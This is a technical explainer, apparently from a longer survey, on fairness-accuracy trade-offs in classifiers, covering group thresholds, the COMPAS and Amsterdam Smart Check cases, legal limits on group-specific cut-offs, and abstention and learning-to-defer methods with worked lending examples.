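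Hardt and colleagues tested several fairness standards on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering Asian, black, Hispanic and white borrowers. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Their hypothetical lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default, so a default loses about 4.6 times what a repaid loan earns.

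| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Best cut-off for each group, no fairness requirement | 100% |
| Same cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Among people who would not have defaulted, black people found it much harder to qualify than white or Asian people when the lender used the same cut-off for everyone. Demographic parity reversed this. Equalized odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because it does not let the lender benefit from the score's greater accuracy for white borrowers.

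### The most accurate rule under demographic parity

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, worked out the most accurate classifier for any permitted gap between the groups' shares of positive decisions. If a person's true label is positive with probability *q*, giving them a positive decision instead of a negative one changes the expected number of errors by (1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q*.

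Approving someone in group 1 also widens the gap, by an amount proportional to 1/*p*₁, since one person makes more difference to the rate of a smaller group. Approving someone in group 0 narrows it in proportion to 1/*p*₀. Now put a price *t* on the gap, so that an approval costs an extra *t*/*p*₁ in group 1 and saves *t*/*p*₀ in group 0. Approval is worthwhile when the total is negative, which gives a different cut-off for each group:

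- in group 1, approve when *q* > 1/2 + *t*/(2*p*₁);
- in group 0, approve when *q* > 1/2 − *t*/(2*p*₀).

The classifier raises *t* from zero until the gap is as small as required. If group 1 makes up 90% of the population, group 0's cut-off moves nine times as far as group 1's.

The lender's groups are the same size, so the cut-offs are 1/2 + *t* in A and 1/2 − *t* in B. No decisions change until *t* reaches 0.3, when the cut-offs are 0.8 and 0.2. At that point the lender is indifferent between approving and rejecting the high scorers in A and the low scorers in B, so it can change as many of these decisions as it needs. Each changed decision narrows the 30-point gap by 0.1 points, so the lender must change 300 decisions to close it.

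*Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification* (Chen, Klochkov and Liu, 2023) gives a formula for the errors added by changing a decision. If the original decision had a probability *c* of being right, reversing it adds 2*c* − 1 expected errors. Here *c* is 0.8, so each change adds 0.6 expected errors and 300 changes add 180. The lender's expected errors among 2,000 applicants rise from 400 to 580, or from 20% to 29%. The increase is the same whether the lender refuses 300 more people in A, approves 300 more in B, or makes 300 changes split between the two.

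| Standard | Decisions changed | Error rate | PPV in A | PPV in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.0% | 80% | 80% |
| Equal opportunity | 188 | 25.6% | 80% | 80% |
| Equalized odds | 227 | 26.8% | 80% | 65% |
| Demographic parity | 300 | 29.0% | 80% | 44% to 80% |

The accuracy loss in the example is large because nobody has a score near the cut-off. With more varied scores, the classifier can first reverse decisions for people at 0.51 or 0.49, which adds only 0.02 expected errors per person, and reverse clearer cases only if necessary. Menon and Williamson prove that the curve of accuracy loss is convex, meaning that each further equal reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. They also show that enforcing fairness lowers accuracy only slightly when the features that predict the outcome reveal little about group membership.

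The rule also works when the classifier does not know a person's group but can estimate it. If *r* is the probability that the person belongs to group 1, the cut-off becomes 1/2 + *t*(*r* − *p*₁)/(2*p*₀*p*₁). With groups of equal size and *t* = 0.3, someone who is 75% likely to belong to group 1 faces a cut-off of 0.65.

### Demographic parity has a cost even with perfect prediction

A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds and equal opportunity automatically, so better data can eliminate the loss of accuracy from enforcing them. But Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the gap in their base rates, however good the data.

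Under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the gap between their base rates. Each error changes the number of positive decisions by one, so a group's share of positive decisions can differ from its base rate by no more than its error rate. Demographic parity gives both groups the same share, *s*, and the distances from *s* to the two base rates add up to at least the gap between those rates. If the two shares may differ by *d*, the minimum sum of error rates falls by *d*.

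With base rates of 50% and 32%, the minimum is 18 points. A lender who knew exactly who would repay would still have to refuse 180 good borrowers in A, lend to 180 people in B who will default, or do some of each. Its error rate would be 9% instead of zero. The bound does not constrain the actual lender, because the two error rates already add up to 40 points without any fairness requirement. The bound gives both groups equal weight, so if one group is small, its members can suffer most of the errors while the overall error rate stays low.

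Zhao and Gordon tested their theory on 1994 US census data, predicting who earned at least $50,000 a year. The base rate was 31% for men and 11% for women. They trained a neural network together with an adversary, a second network trained to predict each person's sex from the first network's internal features. They penalized the first network whenever the adversary predicted correctly.

| Weight of the penalty | Gap in positive decisions | Error rate |
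|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 15.7% |
| 0.1 | 19.0 points | 15.9% |
| 1 | 11.3 points | 16.2% |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 16.6% |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 20.1% |

The network closed five-sixths of the gap while adding less than one point of error. The jump in error to 20.1% is due more to the training method than to fairness itself. Taking the network with a 3.2-point gap and classifying another 0.4% of women as high earners would have reduced the gap to 2.8 points. Because women were about a third of the sample, this would have added at most 0.13 points of error.

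### The cost in Broward County

An error rate counts all mistakes equally, so it is a poor measure when some mistakes lead to violent crime. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) used ProPublica's data to estimate how much violent crime each fairness standard would allow. They trained their own risk model on 3,377 defendants, without using race, and assumed a court that detains 30% of defendants. For each standard, they looked for the cut-offs that would prevent the most violent crime, and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data.

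| Standard | Share of detainees who are low-risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal FPR | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low-risk" here means the court would have released the person if it had considered only public safety. Because the court detains the same number of people in every scenario, each low-risk detainee takes the place of someone more dangerous.

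A single cut-off also has a drawback, because it would detain 40% of black defendants but 18% of white ones. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, the rates would be 32% and 14%.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that group thresholds are the best way to meet these standards. Under equal FPR, for example, a rule might detain some people while releasing more dangerous people in the same group. The court could instead release the first set and detain people from the second. Since the more dangerous people are less likely to be harmless, it could detain more people this way without detaining more harmless ones, and so prevent more crime at the same FPR.

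Like Long, they defend a single cut-off for everyone, but they also show how to abuse it. Suppose 20% of black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and a court detains anyone whose risk score is above 30%. A malicious designer sorts black defendants accurately into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated and the cut-off is the same for everyone, but the court detains only black defendants. A single cut-off is fair only if the score uses the available information equally well for each group.

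### Estimates from 2026

Judging whether a fair classifier loses more accuracy than necessary requires an estimate of the best possible trade-off. In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) estimate it using only each person's group and probability of being positive. They set the group thresholds on part of the data and calculate the error and the gap on the rest, then repeat this for different values of *t*. On artificial data, a set of images labelled by many people, and census income data, their curve had lower error than the fair classifiers they compared it with. One other method gave still lower figures, but it calculates a lower bound that may be impossible to reach.

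The guarantee's formula requires about 860,000 people in the second part of the data alone to estimate the error within one percentage point with 95% confidence, although such guarantees are usually conservative. For the census data, Sharma and colleagues took the probabilities from a logistic regression, so the curve shows the best trade-off only if those probabilities are correct.

Imperfect probabilities also affect Hardt and colleagues' method. They proved that adjusting the best possible score gives the best possible classifier under equalized odds, but a real model's score is never the best possible. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, note that adjusting decisions after training often loses more accuracy than building fairness into the training, but the second approach requires retraining the model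 whenever the permitted gap changes. They propose training the model once, in a way that moves people's scores close to the cut-offs that demographic parity would require, so that later adjustments lose little accuracy. In their experiments this matched or beat methods that need retraining.

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, a widely used tool for setting group thresholds, on 21 combinations of model and dataset. These came from eight evaluations, based on seven independent data sources, covering criminal justice, income, law school, lending, health care and education. Under demographic parity, the tool narrowed the gap between groups in 9 of the 14 combinations where the gap started above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where the gap started below 5 points.

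Four of the five failures at the high end came from tiny groups. Narla measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates, and the COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. Leaving out groups of fewer than 30 people raised the number of successes from 9 to 13. The fifth failure came from a model that had almost memorized its training data, and the failure disappeared when Narla set the cut-offs using data the model had not seen.

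The loss of accuracy varied widely. On the law school data, three models closed nearly all of the gap but lost 15.9, 14.8 and 1.0 percentage points of accuracy. The loss was between 7.1 and 13.3 points on the health data, and at most 3.5 points on COMPAS and the census data.

The larger figures probably overstate how much accuracy is lost to fairness. The original models used the usual cut-off of 0.5, while the tool chose cut-offs to maximize balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. If 90% of people are positive, the best cut-off for balanced accuracy is 0.9, and moving there from 0.5 raises the ordinary error rate even with no fairness requirement. Narla acknowledges this but did not run the comparison that would separate the two effects. In one set of consumer loans, the original model predicted default for under 4% of borrowers. With the tool's cut-offs,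 it predicted default for about 40% in every income band, though only 20% defaulted, which made the predictions much less useful.

### When the measured cost is misleading

All these figures measure accuracy against recorded outcomes, which may be biased. Police may arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, or a company's past managers may have underrated women. A fairer classifier appears to make mistakes when it disagrees with a biased record.

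Suppose the lender's records are wrong about B, and 50% of B would really repay, just as in A. The 160 good borrowers among B's high scorers are correctly recorded, so the other 340 must be among the 800 low scorers, whose true chance of repaying is 42.5% rather than 20%. If the lender reaches demographic parity by approving 300 of these low scorers at random, it adds 45 errors, not the 180 calculated from its records. The faulty records therefore account for three-quarters of the measured loss of accuracy. The rest of the loss is real because a low scorer in B is still slightly more likely to default than to repay. If the lender could find out which low scorers had been misjudged, approving them would make its decisions more accurate.

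In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) ran simulations with controlled label bias and found that fairness and accuracy could improve together when accuracy was measured against the unbiased labels. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020) traced the trade-off to features that separate positive and negative cases less clearly in one group than in the other. They argued that collecting better features for the group with less clear separation can improve both fairness and accuracy.

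These arguments are strongest when the label depends on someone's judgement or on whom an institution chose to scrutinize, as with arrests, performance reviews and fraud investigations. They are weaker when the label is the outcome itself, such as whether a borrower missed a payment. Anyone who argues that labels are biased needs evidence of the bias's size and direction to tell whether a measured loss of accuracy is real.

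Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) make a more practical objection in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied real projects in areas such as education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety, where an agency could help only a limited number of people. When they adjusted the selection to meet equal opportunity, the share of correct selections barely fell.

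The theory of group thresholds explains how this can happen. When the number of places is fixed, each adjustment replaces one person with another, and the expected loss in correct selections is the difference between their probabilities. If an agency with 1,000 places replaces 100 people who have a 62% chance of needing help with 100 who have a 58% chance, it loses four correct selections on average, or 0.4 percentage points of PPV. The loss is small when the original gap is modest and many people have scores close to the cut-off, and large when the gap is wide and the scores are far from the cut-off, as they are for the lender. Fixing the number of places does not guarantee a small loss, since the imaginary court in Broward County also had a fixed number and its loss was substantial.

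### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A model that meets a fairness standard in testing may not meet it in use. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported on Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam built to pick out welfare applications for further investigation. The city wanted the burden of needless investigations to fall evenly across groups, so it focused on how often the model wrongly flagged people in each one. This is close to the measure ProPublica used against COMPAS.

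The first version of Amsterdam's model wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others. The city corrected this by reweighting the training data, then tested the model on real applications in 2023. In this pilot, the model was instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. The reweighting had balanced the errors among past applicants, but the new applicants were different. The model also did no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and Amsterdam dropped the project.

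### Whether group thresholds are legal

Group-specific thresholds treat two people with the same score differently because of their race or sex. Many anti-discrimination laws forbid this, whatever the purpose.

American law is most explicit about employment. Since 1991 Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has forbidden employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on similar grounds but exempts certain programmes that serve disadvantaged borrowers. The Constitution allows public bodies to classify people by race only when the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. The Supreme Court applied that test in 2023 when it ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. A court that used a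 different detention cut-off for black defendants would have to meet the same test.

Title VII also restricts tests that put one group at a disadvantage without a good business reason, so an American employer can face legal trouble for ignoring a gap as well as for correcting it with group thresholds. A safer approach is to look for a test that predicts equally well with a smaller gap, then apply one cut-off to everybody. Chen and colleagues' method does not need to know anyone's group when it makes a decision, but this may not solve the legal problem, because the method estimates each person's group from other features and uses the estimate to decide whose result to change.

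European Union directives ban direct discrimination by race and sex in employment and in access to goods and services, but let member states take positive action to make up for disadvantages. The Court of Justice has interpreted this exception narrowly. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar preference because the employer still had to consider each candidate individually. Automatically applying a different threshold to each group looks more like the rule in *Kalanke*, and goes further, since it can prefer a candidate with a lower score. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That makes it easier to measure a gap between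 groups, but does not create an exception to the ban on direct discrimination.

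## The first proposals to abstain for the sake of fairness, 2018

Group thresholds close a gap between groups by giving some people the decision that is less likely to be correct, which adds errors. In 2018 two teams of computer scientists proposed leaving some cases undecided instead. One team, at the University of Toronto, trained classifiers to recognize which cases a reviewer handles well. The other, in and around Boston, proved that a classifier that abstains can have equal PPV, NPV, FPR and FNR in both groups among the cases it decides. When base rates differ, the theorems of 2016 and 2017 rule this out for an imperfect classifier that decides every case.

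### A "reject option" that leaves nobody undecided

Fairness researchers had already used the name of Chow's idea, the reject option, for a method that does not abstain. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, extended a method that three of them had introduced in 2012. The method first picks out the cases that Chow's rule would leave undecided, where the larger of *p* and 1 − *p* is at most some number θ between 0.5 and 1. The classifier then decides these cases itself rather than passing them to a reviewer. It gives a positive (here, desirable) decision to those from the disadvantaged group and a negative decision to the rest.

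This amounts to a threshold of 1 − θ for the disadvantaged group and θ for the other, or 0.4 and 0.6 when θ = 0.6. Kamiran and colleagues also describe the rule as weighting the two kinds of error differently. In the disadvantaged group, wrongly refusing someone counts as θ/(1 − θ) times as bad as wrongly approving someone, which is 1.5 times when θ = 0.6, and in the other group the ratio is reversed. If the groups are equally large, but not otherwise, these are the thresholds that Menon and Williamson later proved to be the most accurate under demographic parity.

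The textbook chapter *Post-processing Algorithms* works through an example with six citizens and four non-citizens. With a cut-off of 0.5, all six citizens and one non-citizen get a positive decision. With θ = 0.7, four people's decisions change, so four citizens and three non-citizens get a positive decision. The number of wrong decisions rises from one to three.

The method can also overshoot. In the running example, the lender's decisions don't change while θ is below 0.8. At 0.8 the region includes every applicant, so the lender refuses everyone in A and lends to everyone in B, and its error rate jumps from 20% to 59%. Choosing at random among people with the same score, as Hardt and colleagues do, avoids such jumps.

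Kamiran and colleagues justify the method with a theory of how past decisions became biased. In their theory, a biased manager first judges applicants on merit, then slightly raises the scores of those from the favoured group or lowers the scores of the others. This changes the outcome only for applicants near the cut-off, so those are the past decisions to distrust. Like other arguments from biased labels, this one is stronger for hiring or admissions than for loan repayments. Even when the labels are biased, someone has to choose θ. Kamiran and colleagues suggest estimating it from unbiased data, if any exist, or asking an expert.

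They also offer two variants. One trains several classifiers and reassigns the people on whom the classifiers disagree. The other borrows from "situation testing", a legal procedure that compares how an employer or landlord treats similar applicants from different groups. If a woman's score falls in the uncertain region, the classifier finds the men most similar to her and gives her the decision that most of them received. This changes fewer decisions, because a woman's decision stays the same if similar men fared no better.

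AIF360, an open-source toolkit for measuring and reducing bias, still calls the method "reject option classification", and its version also decides every case.

### Learning to defer

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) consider a classifier that either makes the final decision itself or passes the case to a reviewer, who then makes the final decision. They first released the paper in November 2017 and published it in 2018.

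They use "reject" and "defer" for two different things. A classifier that learns to reject pays a fixed penalty whenever it abstains, as in Chow's rule. A classifier that learns to defer also pays for the reviewer's mistakes. Let *s* be 1 if the classifier abstains on a case and 0 if it decides, let each loss be 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and let γ be the penalty for using the reviewer. Training minimizes the total, over all cases, of one of these:

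- rejecting: (1 − *s*) × classifier's loss + *s* × γ
- deferring: (1 − *s*) × classifier's loss + *s* × (reviewer's loss + γ)

Suppose γ is 0.05 and the lender employs a loan officer who is wrong about 5% of applicants in A but 25% of applicants in B, where she knows fewer people. Deciding an applicant automatically has an expected loss of 0.2. Passing an applicant to the officer has an expected loss of 0.1 in A and 0.3 in B. A classifier that learns to defer therefore passes everyone in A to the officer and decides everyone in B itself, which lowers the overall error rate from 20% to 12.5%. A classifier that learns to reject treats the two groups alike, because its own error rate is 20% in both. With a penalty of 0.05, it sends everyone to the officer, and the overall error rate is 15%.

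In a medical example from Madras and colleagues, a program for detecting melanoma may be unreliable on tumours with little pigment, but it should still make the diagnosis if the doctor is even worse at spotting them. It should also leave the diagnosis to a doctor who knows the patient well, even when it is fairly confident.

"Predict Responsibly" proves that learning to reject and learning to defer have the same objective when the reviewer is always right, since the reviewer's loss is then zero. The same holds if the reviewer is wrong equally often on every kind of case, because one can add that constant error rate to the penalty for abstaining. Learning to defer therefore improves on learning to reject only when the reviewer is better at some cases than at others.

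Training requires past cases that include both the true outcome and the reviewer's decision, but not the extra information the reviewer had. It compares the classifier's mistakes with the reviewer's, so the classifier learns which kinds of cases the reviewer handles better. Since standard training methods cannot adjust a yes-or-no choice gradually, the classifier produces a probability of deferring, and training minimizes the expected loss. Madras and colleagues also tested a simpler version, which trains an ordinary classifier and then searches 1,000 random combinations of cut-offs. Each group has an upper and a lower cut-off, and the classifier defers on scores between them.

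To make the system fair, they add a penalty to the loss equal to a weight α times the average of the gaps in FPR and FNR. For the lender, the gaps are 14 and 30 points, so the average is 22. They measure these gaps on the final decisions, including the reviewer's. A classifier can therefore learn to keep cases away from a reviewer who treats one group badly, or to offset that reviewer's bias with its own decisions.

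### Tests with simulated reviewers

No people took part as reviewers in the experiments. Madras and colleagues trained a second neural network to play the part, and gave it a piece of information that the classifier lacked. They used two datasets:

- For 11,027 COMPAS records, the task was to predict reoffending, with fairness between black and other defendants. The reviewer also knew whether a defendant had reoffended violently. Its error rate was 24%, compared with 29% for an ordinary classifier.
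- For 66,813 patients in the Heritage Health insurance data, the task was to predict whether a patient had any of the serious conditions counted by the Charlson Index, which doctors use to estimate the risk of death. Fairness was between people over and under 70. The reviewer also knew the patient's main type of illness, and its error rate was 16%, compared with 21%.

With these accurate reviewers, which had no training in fairness, classifiers that learned to defer achieved a better combination of accuracy and fairness than classifiers that learned to reject. Both did better than classifiers that decided every case. The advantage of deferring over rejecting was greatest when the classifier deferred often. This advantage came mainly from smaller gaps between groups, since the reviewers were already accurate.

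Next they made the reviewer heavily biased by rewarding it in training for widening the gaps. Across more than 1,000 settings on the COMPAS data, the deferring classifiers adapted by sending the reviewer fewer cases, often under 20%, and by deferring at different rates for the two groups. The rejecting classifiers had no information about the reviewer, so they could not adapt.

To make the last reviewer unreliable with some people, Madras and colleagues reversed 30% of its decisions about defendants younger than average and about male patients. A reviewer that had been wrong about 24% of younger defendants would then be wrong about roughly 40% of them. The reviewer was now less accurate overall than the classifier, but the two together were more accurate than either alone. The deferring classifiers passed more older defendants and more women to the reviewer, and the system's accuracy kept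 improving until they had passed on about 40% of cases. Madras and colleagues also split each dataset into four subgroups, by the protected attribute and by whether the reviewer was reliable, and found that the most accurate systems also had the highest accuracy in their worst subgroup. When they added the fairness penalty, rejecting did little better than deciding every case.

The experiments are good evidence that a classifier can learn the strengths and weaknesses of a reviewer who behaves consistently. They are weaker evidence of how much it would gain from a real reviewer. The COMPAS reviewer knew which defendants had later reoffended violently, and therefore knew the correct answer for them. No judge has that information at a bail hearing. Few organisations have a reviewer's decision on every past case. The penalty γ also controls the number of deferred cases only indirectly, so an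 organisation with a fixed number of reviewers would have to try different values until the workload fitted.

### Equal PPV and NPV with two cut-offs

In *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, first released in 2018, Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019) take a more mathematical approach. They study what a rule can achieve using only a person's group and a score that is calibrated within groups. They call abstaining "deferring", but their rules don't take the reviewer into account, so Madras and colleagues would call it "rejecting".

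With a calibrated score, a group's PPV is the average score of its members who get positive decisions, and its NPV is 1 minus the average score of those who get negative ones. Raising the cut-off therefore tends to raise PPV and lower NPV. If each group has a single cut-off, the classifier can usually match the groups' PPVs or their NPVs, but not both, because moving a cut-off changes both.

Canetti and colleagues prove that two cut-offs per group solve this problem. The classifier gives a positive decision above the upper cut-off, a negative one below the lower cut-off, and none in between. PPV now depends only on the upper cut-off and NPV only on the lower one. The proof goes as follows:

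1. Choose a PPV that is above every group's base rate and below the highest score. In each group, move the upper cut-off until the average score above it equals that PPV, choosing at random among people exactly at the cut-off if necessary.
2. Match the NPVs in the same way with the lower cut-offs.
3. If the lower cut-off in some group ends up above the upper one, move the two towards each other until they meet. This can only raise that group's PPV and NPV.
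4. Move the cut-offs in the other groups further apart until their PPVs and NPVs match the new values, and repeat if another group still has crossed cut-offs.

The theorem requires at least two different scores, each of which must occur in every group. If everyone in a group has the group's base rate as their score, the group's PPV equals its base rate whatever the cut-offs.

Sometimes two cut-offs equalize FPR and FNR as well. In one example from Canetti and colleagues, both groups have a base rate of 50%. The scores in group 1 are spread evenly from 0 to 1, while those in group 2 cluster around 0.5, with density 6*s*(1 − *s*). The classifier makes a decision for everyone in group 1, using a cut-off of 0.5. In group 2 it abstains on the 32% of people with scores between about 0.39 and 0.61. Both groups then have a PPV and NPV of 75%, and an FPR and FNR of 25%.

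Canetti and colleagues found no similar example with unequal base rates, but one is easy to construct from theirs. If some of the undecided people in group 2 had scores just above 0.5 instead of just below it, and their true chances of being positive rose to match, the base rate of group 2 would rise above 50%. None of the four measures would change, because the classifier does not decide these people. But such cases depend on a lucky fit between the two distributions, and two cut-offs generally do not equalize all four measures.

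They tested the two cut-offs on 5,278 defendants in ProPublica's data, of whom 3,175 were black and 2,103 white. They did not choose at random among people with the same score, so the match is only approximate. The conference version of *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* gives these results:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 68.2% | 67.7% |
| NPV | 69.9% | 68.4% |
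| Abstention rate | 20% | 9% |

The classifier leaves about 16% of all defendants undecided, but it is much stricter with black defendants because, with the same cut-off for everyone, they have a higher PPV and a lower NPV than white defendants. To equalize the PPVs, the classifier has to start calling black defendants high-risk at a lower score than white defendants. To equalize the NPVs, it also has to stop calling black defendants low-risk at a lower score. A black defendant can therefore get a worse result than a white defendant with the same score. Canetti and colleagues point out that equalizing PPVs can have the same effect in lending, where it may require an easier cut-off for the group that is already better off.

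### Equalizing all four measures

Canetti and colleagues equalize PPV, NPV, FPR and FNR together by having the classifier abstain at random, with a probability that depends on a person's score and group, so that the remaining cases in both groups have the same distribution of scores. The classifier then applies one rule, such as a cut-off of 0.5, to all of them.

Their Claim 4.1 explains why this is enough. The classifier abstains at random among people with the same score in the same group, so calibration is preserved, and 80% of the remaining people with a score of 0.8 are still truly positive. If the decided cases in both groups have the same distribution of scores, and the same share of people at each score is positive, then any rule that ignores group membership produces two-by-two tables with the same proportions for both groups. Every measure calculated from those tables is therefore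 equal. This does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because the decided cases in the two groups have equal base rates.

Theorem 4.1 gives the rate of abstention for each score. Let *P*(*s*) be the share of a group with score *s*, and *T*(*s*) the share that the classifier should have among its decided cases. The probability of abstaining on someone with score *s* is

*Q*(*s*) = 1 − (1 − Δ) × *T*(*s*)/*P*(*s*)

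where Δ is the abstention rate for the whole group:

Δ = 1 − the smallest value of *P*(*s*)/*T*(*s*)

Multiplying *P*(*s*) by 1 − *Q*(*s*), the probability of deciding, gives (1 − Δ) × *T*(*s*), the share of the whole group that has score *s* and gets a decision. Dividing by 1 − Δ, the share of the group that gets any decision, leaves the target share, *T*(*s*). The formula for Δ follows because abstaining can only remove people. The score that is scarcest compared with the target limits how many people the classifier can keep, so it keeps everyone with that score and abstains on the surplus at the others. The method requires only that every score in the target occur in the group.

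The lender has 500 low scorers and 500 high scorers in group A, and 800 low scorers and 200 high scorers in group B. It can keep the smaller of the two groups' counts at each score, so it keeps 500 people at 0.2 and 200 at 0.8 in each group. The target shares are therefore 5/7 and 2/7. In A, *P*(*s*)/*T*(*s*) is 0.7 for the low scorers and 1.75 for the high scorers, so Δ is 0.3. The lender makes a decision on every low scorer in A and abstains on 300 of the high scorers, or 60%. In B, Δ is also 0.3, but the lender makes a decision on every high scorer and abstains on 300 of the low scorers, or 37.5%.

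| Decided cases | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8: will repay (TP) | 160 | 160 |
| Score 0.8: will not repay (FP) | 40 | 40 |
| Score 0.2: will repay (FN) | 100 | 100 |
| Score 0.2: will not repay (TN) | 400 | 400 |
| Base rate | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Share of positive decisions | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| PPV and NPV | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| FNR | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Risk | 20% | 20% |

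The decisions also satisfy demographic parity, and the error rate among decided cases stays at 20%. Using group thresholds to satisfy demographic parity alone raised the error rate to 29%.

When both groups have the same abstention rate, the lowest possible rate is the total variation distance between their score distributions. This is half the sum of the differences between the groups' shares at each score. For the lender, the shares differ by 30 points at 0.2 and by 30 points at 0.8, so the distance is 30%. The more the groups' scores differ, the more people the classifier has to leave undecided.

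### Abstaining in one group only

The classifier can also abstain in only one group, so that the mix of scores among the people it decides on matches the other group's. To match A to B, the lender would decide on all 500 low scorers in A but only 125 of the high scorers. To match B to A, it would decide on all 200 high scorers in B but only 200 of the low scorers.

| | Both groups | A only | B only |
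|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided in A | 30% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Undecided in B | 30% | 0% | 60% |
| Undecided overall | 30% | 18.8% | 30% |
| Share of positive decisions | 28.6% | 20% | 50% |
| FPR | 9.1% | 5.9% | 20% |
| FNR | 38.5% | 50% | 20% |

PPV and NPV are 80% in every version. Abstaining only in A leaves the fewest people undecided, and no other target distribution would leave fewer. But in each group it refuses half of the decided applicants who would repay. Abstaining only in B gives the lowest FNR but leaves most of group B waiting for a reviewer.

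None of these versions gives a loan to anyone the lender would previously have refused. In the two-sided version, 160 good borrowers in B still get loans straight away, as before. The number in A falls from 400 to 160, because the lender sends 240 good borrowers with high scores to a reviewer. Whether anyone benefits depends on what the reviewer decides.

The equality also depends on leaving undecided people out of the calculation. Canetti and colleagues also discuss counting every abstention as correct, which may suit a doctor who responds by ordering a very accurate test, or counting every abstention as a mistake. The rates for the two-sided version are as follows.

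| Undecided people | FPR in A | FPR in B | FNR in A | FNR in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 9.1% | 9.1% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Counted as correct | 8.0% | 5.9% | 20.0% | 31.3% |
| Counted as mistakes | 20.0% | 41.2% | 68.0% | 50.0% |

If an abstention is harmless, good borrowers in B are still worse off than those in A, but if it is as bad as a refusal, good borrowers in A are worse off. Canetti and colleagues also note that once a reviewer has decided the remaining cases, the impossibility theorems apply again to the whole process.

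Another objection is that applicants with the same score are treated differently, even within A. A lottery gives each high scorer in A a 60% chance of going to a reviewer, while a high scorer in B gets a loan at once. The difference between groups raises much the same legal problem as a group threshold, at least where a review brings delay or expense.

### Equalizing all four measures in the COMPAS data

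Canetti and colleagues applied all three versions to the same 5,278 defendants. Abstaining only on black defendants left about 36% of all defendants undecided, or about 60% of the black defendants. Abstaining only on white defendants left roughly a quarter of all defendants undecided, or 67% of the white defendants. Abstaining at the same rate in both groups left about 25% of each undecided. Equalizing all four measures left at least 50% more people undecided than equalizing PPV and NPV alone.

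The four measures match exactly only if a given score means the same thing in both groups, which is only roughly true of COMPAS. Matching the score distributions does not remove the remaining differences.

### Why confident cases go undecided

Chow's rule abstains on scores near 0.5, but in the COMPAS data, the method for equalizing all four measures abstains mostly on people with very high or very low scores. The method has to remove people at scores where one group has a surplus, and when base rates differ, the surpluses tend to be at the ends of the scale.

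ProPublica's counts show how large they are. A score of 1 went to 29% of white defendants but 11% of black ones, while a score of 10 went to 7% of black defendants and 2% of white ones. In the middle of the scale the shares are similar. Applying the formula to these counts, with the same abstention rate in both groups, gives the following probabilities:

| Score | Abstain on black defendants | Abstain on white defendants |
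|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 60% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% |
| 5 | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 67% | 0% |

The classifier therefore decides nearly all the doubtful cases in the middle, but abstains on most of the white defendants who seem safest and most of the black defendants who seem most dangerous.

This can make the decided cases less accurate than if the classifier had decided every case. The lender in the running example avoids the problem only because its decisions are all equally uncertain. Suppose instead that the applicants have scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, with 200, 400 and 400 people at these scores in A, and 400, 400 and 200 in B. If the lender decides every case, its error rate is 26% in both groups. To match the score distributions, it abstains on 200 people with a score of 0.9 in A and 200 with a score of 0.1 in B. Its decisions on these people had only a 10% chance of being wrong, so the error rate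 among the remaining applicants rises to 30%.

With Chow's rule, the lender could abstain on the same number of people, 200 with a score of 0.5 in each group, and lower the error rate to 20%. But if it approved the other 200 people with that score, the FPR would be 44% in A and 25% in B, and the FNR would be 4% in A and 12.5% in B.

The lender can have both low error and equal rates if it leaves more people undecided. Canetti and colleagues allow any target distribution whose scores occur in both groups, so the lender can choose one without the uncertain score of 0.5. In each group, it would then decide the applications of 200 people with a score of 0.1 and 200 with a score of 0.9. All four measures would be the same for both groups and the error rate would be 10%, but 60% of applicants would wait for a reviewer.

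## The finding of 2020 that abstaining on uncertain cases can widen gaps between groups

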